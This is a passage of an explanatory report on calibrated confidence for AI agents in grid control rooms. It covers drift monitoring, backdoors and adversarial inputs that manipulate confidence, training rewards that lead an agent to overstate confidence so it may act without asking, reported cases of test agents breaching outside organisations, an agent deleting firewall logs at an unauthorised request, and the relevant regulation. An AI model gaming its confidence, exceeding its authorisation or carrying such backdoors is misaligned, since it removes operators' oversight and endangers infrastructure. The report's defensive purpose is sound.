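The new version makes fewer errors overall but six times as many unassisted ones, because it gives high confidence to twice as many proposals. Engineers should prevent automatic changes to the model version in use, repeat the replay and simulation tests before an update, and run the new version alongside the old one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a way to return to a version known to behave well. An operator using a supplier's hosted model would need a contract that prevents updates without notice.

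### Detecting a change when outcomes arrive late

Engineers may need weeks to review whether an action was right. Until then, they can watch signals that don't depend on the outcome.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on a fixed set of past cases, repeated daily | A changed model, prompt or tool | A change on the grid |
| Distribution of the agent's inputs | More storms, or a replaced sensor | A new relation between familiar inputs and the right action |
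| Share of proposals above the threshold | A shift in the agent's confidence | Errors that leave confidence unchanged |
| Refusals by the physical check and edits by operators | More unsafe or unsuitable proposals | Mistakes that the check and the operators also make |

Suppose 40% of proposals normally exceed the threshold, but 55 of the last 100 did. A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The agent may have become overconfident, or it may have received easier cases. Engineers have to review some of the new proposals to find out which. Until they know, the control room can require approval for every action.

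CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of true ones. If calibration fails in 2% of weeks, and a detector catches 90% of failures but gives a false alarm in 5% of normal weeks, only about 27% of its alarms will be correct. An extra review is a reasonable response to one alarm, but shutting down the agent each time would be expensive.

Early results can also overstate the error rate, because reviewers often examine incidents before routine successes. After a week, they might have judged 20 of 200 proposals and found 8 errors, an apparent error rate of 40%. If the other 180 contain two more errors, the true rate is 5%. Engineers should compare the number of errors found within a week with the number found after the same delay in earlier periods.

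Someone has to follow a confirmed problem until it is resolved. Zhang and colleagues propose a lifecycle in which an uncertainty is detected, characterised, mitigated and resolved. In a control room, engineers might detect a shift in confidence, trace it to a new current sensor, require approval for actions based on that sensor, and restore normal operation after recalibrating.

### Manipulated confidence

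An attacker can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), Zeng, Jin and colleagues planted backdoors in four language models that answered multiple-choice questions. A hidden trigger in the input changed the probabilities of the options but left the top answer the same. The attack succeeded every time with all three types of trigger.

Crafted inputs can have a similar effect on an untampered model. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to the images shown to image classifiers. The classifiers became more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones (an AUROC below 0.5), but their accuracy did not fall. The attack worked against ensembles too, so averaging several models is not a sufficient defence. Neither experiment involved an agent or physical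 infrastructure.

In a control room, raising an agent's confidence could let it take a wrong action without asking the operator, while lowering that confidence could overwhelm the operator with questions. An agent that makes 600 proposals in a 12-hour shift and normally refers 90 of them would ask a question every 72 seconds, on average, if low confidence made it refer them all.

Ordinary accuracy tests would miss both attacks. Engineers can repeat reviewed cases with harmless changes in wording or format and look for large shifts in confidence when the answer stays the same. This may expose unstable scores, but it would find a backdoor only if a test happened to contain the trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends requiring agents to prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. That protects against later tampering, but not against a backdoor already in the approved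 version.

If a separately developed model provides a second confidence estimate, the attacker has to defeat that too. The most dependable defence is to limit what the agent is allowed to do when confidence is high. The physical check and the ban on disconnecting customers without approval still apply even if an attacker raises the agent's confidence to 0.999.

### Training that rewards stated confidence

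Training can distort a model's stated confidence even without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that developers typically train language models to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. Rewarding a model based on its stated confidence can correct this distortion or make it worse, depending on the reward formula.

Suppose a model earns *c* points for a correct answer and loses *c* points for a wrong one, where *c* is its stated confidence. If its true chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is

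*pc* − (1 − *p*)*c* = *c*(2*p* − 1)

Whenever *p* is above 0.5, the model gets the highest expected score by stating complete certainty. With a squared-error penalty, as in the Brier score, the model does best by stating *p*, because stating any other value *c* raises the expected penalty by (*c* − *p*)².

This incentive can disappear when confidence also determines whether the agent may act. Suppose the agent has an 85% chance of being right and must state a confidence of at least 0.94 to act alone. Stating 0.94 instead of 0.85 raises the expected penalty by (0.94 − 0.85)² = 0.0081. If training also gives a bonus of more than 0.0081 for finishing without asking the operator, the agent scores higher by stating 0.94.

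Recalibration cannot fully repair this damage. If the agent states 0.94 for proposals with true chances of both 85% and 94%, recalibration will give them all the same new number. Engineers should keep the threshold out of the training reward and estimate confidence with a separate component that is not rewarded when the agent acts alone.

### Confidence and permission

A correct estimate that an action will succeed doesn't show that the agent is allowed to take it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached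 three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

In cases like these, a better estimate of success could make an unauthorised action more likely, because the agent would know which intrusion was most likely to work. The control room therefore needs three separate conditions for an agent to act alone:

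act alone only if (authorised) and (passes the physical check) and (*p* > threshold)

A high value of *p* can't compensate for a missing authorisation, even if the expected loss from acting is small.

The authorisation check also has to consider who made the request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical agent with broad access for installing software updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs. Similarly, a maintenance planner could get a control-room agent to open a breaker by attaching the request to a routine schedule change.

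The Centre recommends checking authorisation at every request, because a permission granted at start-up may be out of date when the agent uses it. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, and the agent shouldn't be able to change its own privileges. The Centre also suggests reducing an agent's trust score after unusual behaviour. A low score is a good reason to remove permissions, but a long record of success shouldn't lead to new ones.

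Engineers can test whether an agent stays within its authority by simulating an overload that only a neighbouring utility's generator could relieve in time. If the agent can reach that generator's controls but has no authority over them, it should hand the decision over. Engineers should count any blocked attempt to use the controls as a failure, because the agent would have used them if the block had been missing.

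### What official documents require

CISA's voluntary guidance of December 2025 advises infrastructure operators to learn when an AI system gives unreliable results, and to set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, and says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

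The guidance includes a fictional plan for predicting generator failures. The plan's goals are to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires false alarms to be rare. It sets no target for how well stated probabilities should match outcomes, and the guidance does not call for calibrated uncertainty anywhere.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* followed on 1 May 2026, according to a notice from CISA (2026), one of its six authoring agencies. This document comes closer because it asks organisations to make agents stop and consult a person "in uncertain scenarios" by default. But it doesn't explain how to measure uncertainty or require anyone to test the measurement. An overconfident agent could follow this rule and still continue, because it wouldn't classify the situation as uncertain.

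The May guidance also recommends that several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and that a human also approve them when the stakes are high. If the agents are copies of one model, they may approve the same mistake. The guidance's advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility is more useful here, because a calibrated estimate could supply the likelihood.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

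The high-risk category for infrastructure covers only systems intended as safety components, so some control-room agents will fall outside it, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of draft European Commission guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Under the amended act, a component can qualify because it serves a safety function or because its failure would endanger people or property. An agent used solely for convenience or efficiency qualifies only if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that relieves overloaded lines would therefore be more likely to qualify than one that writes maintenance reports.

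The European Union also made an exception for systems already in service. If a private utility introduces a high-risk agent before December 2027, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change, although a new model can invalidate all previous calibration tests.

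The act's closest requirement to calibration is a duty to test high-risk systems before use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A provider could meet this requirement by testing against a limit on the overall error rate, even if the agent never stated a confidence value. The act also requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether confidence values match outcomes.

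Therefore, none of the three explicitly requires calibrated uncertainty, but a utility could include it among its own thresholds for Article 9. For example, it could require that at most 6% of unassisted actions with a confidence above 0.94 are wrong, both in storms and in mild weather.
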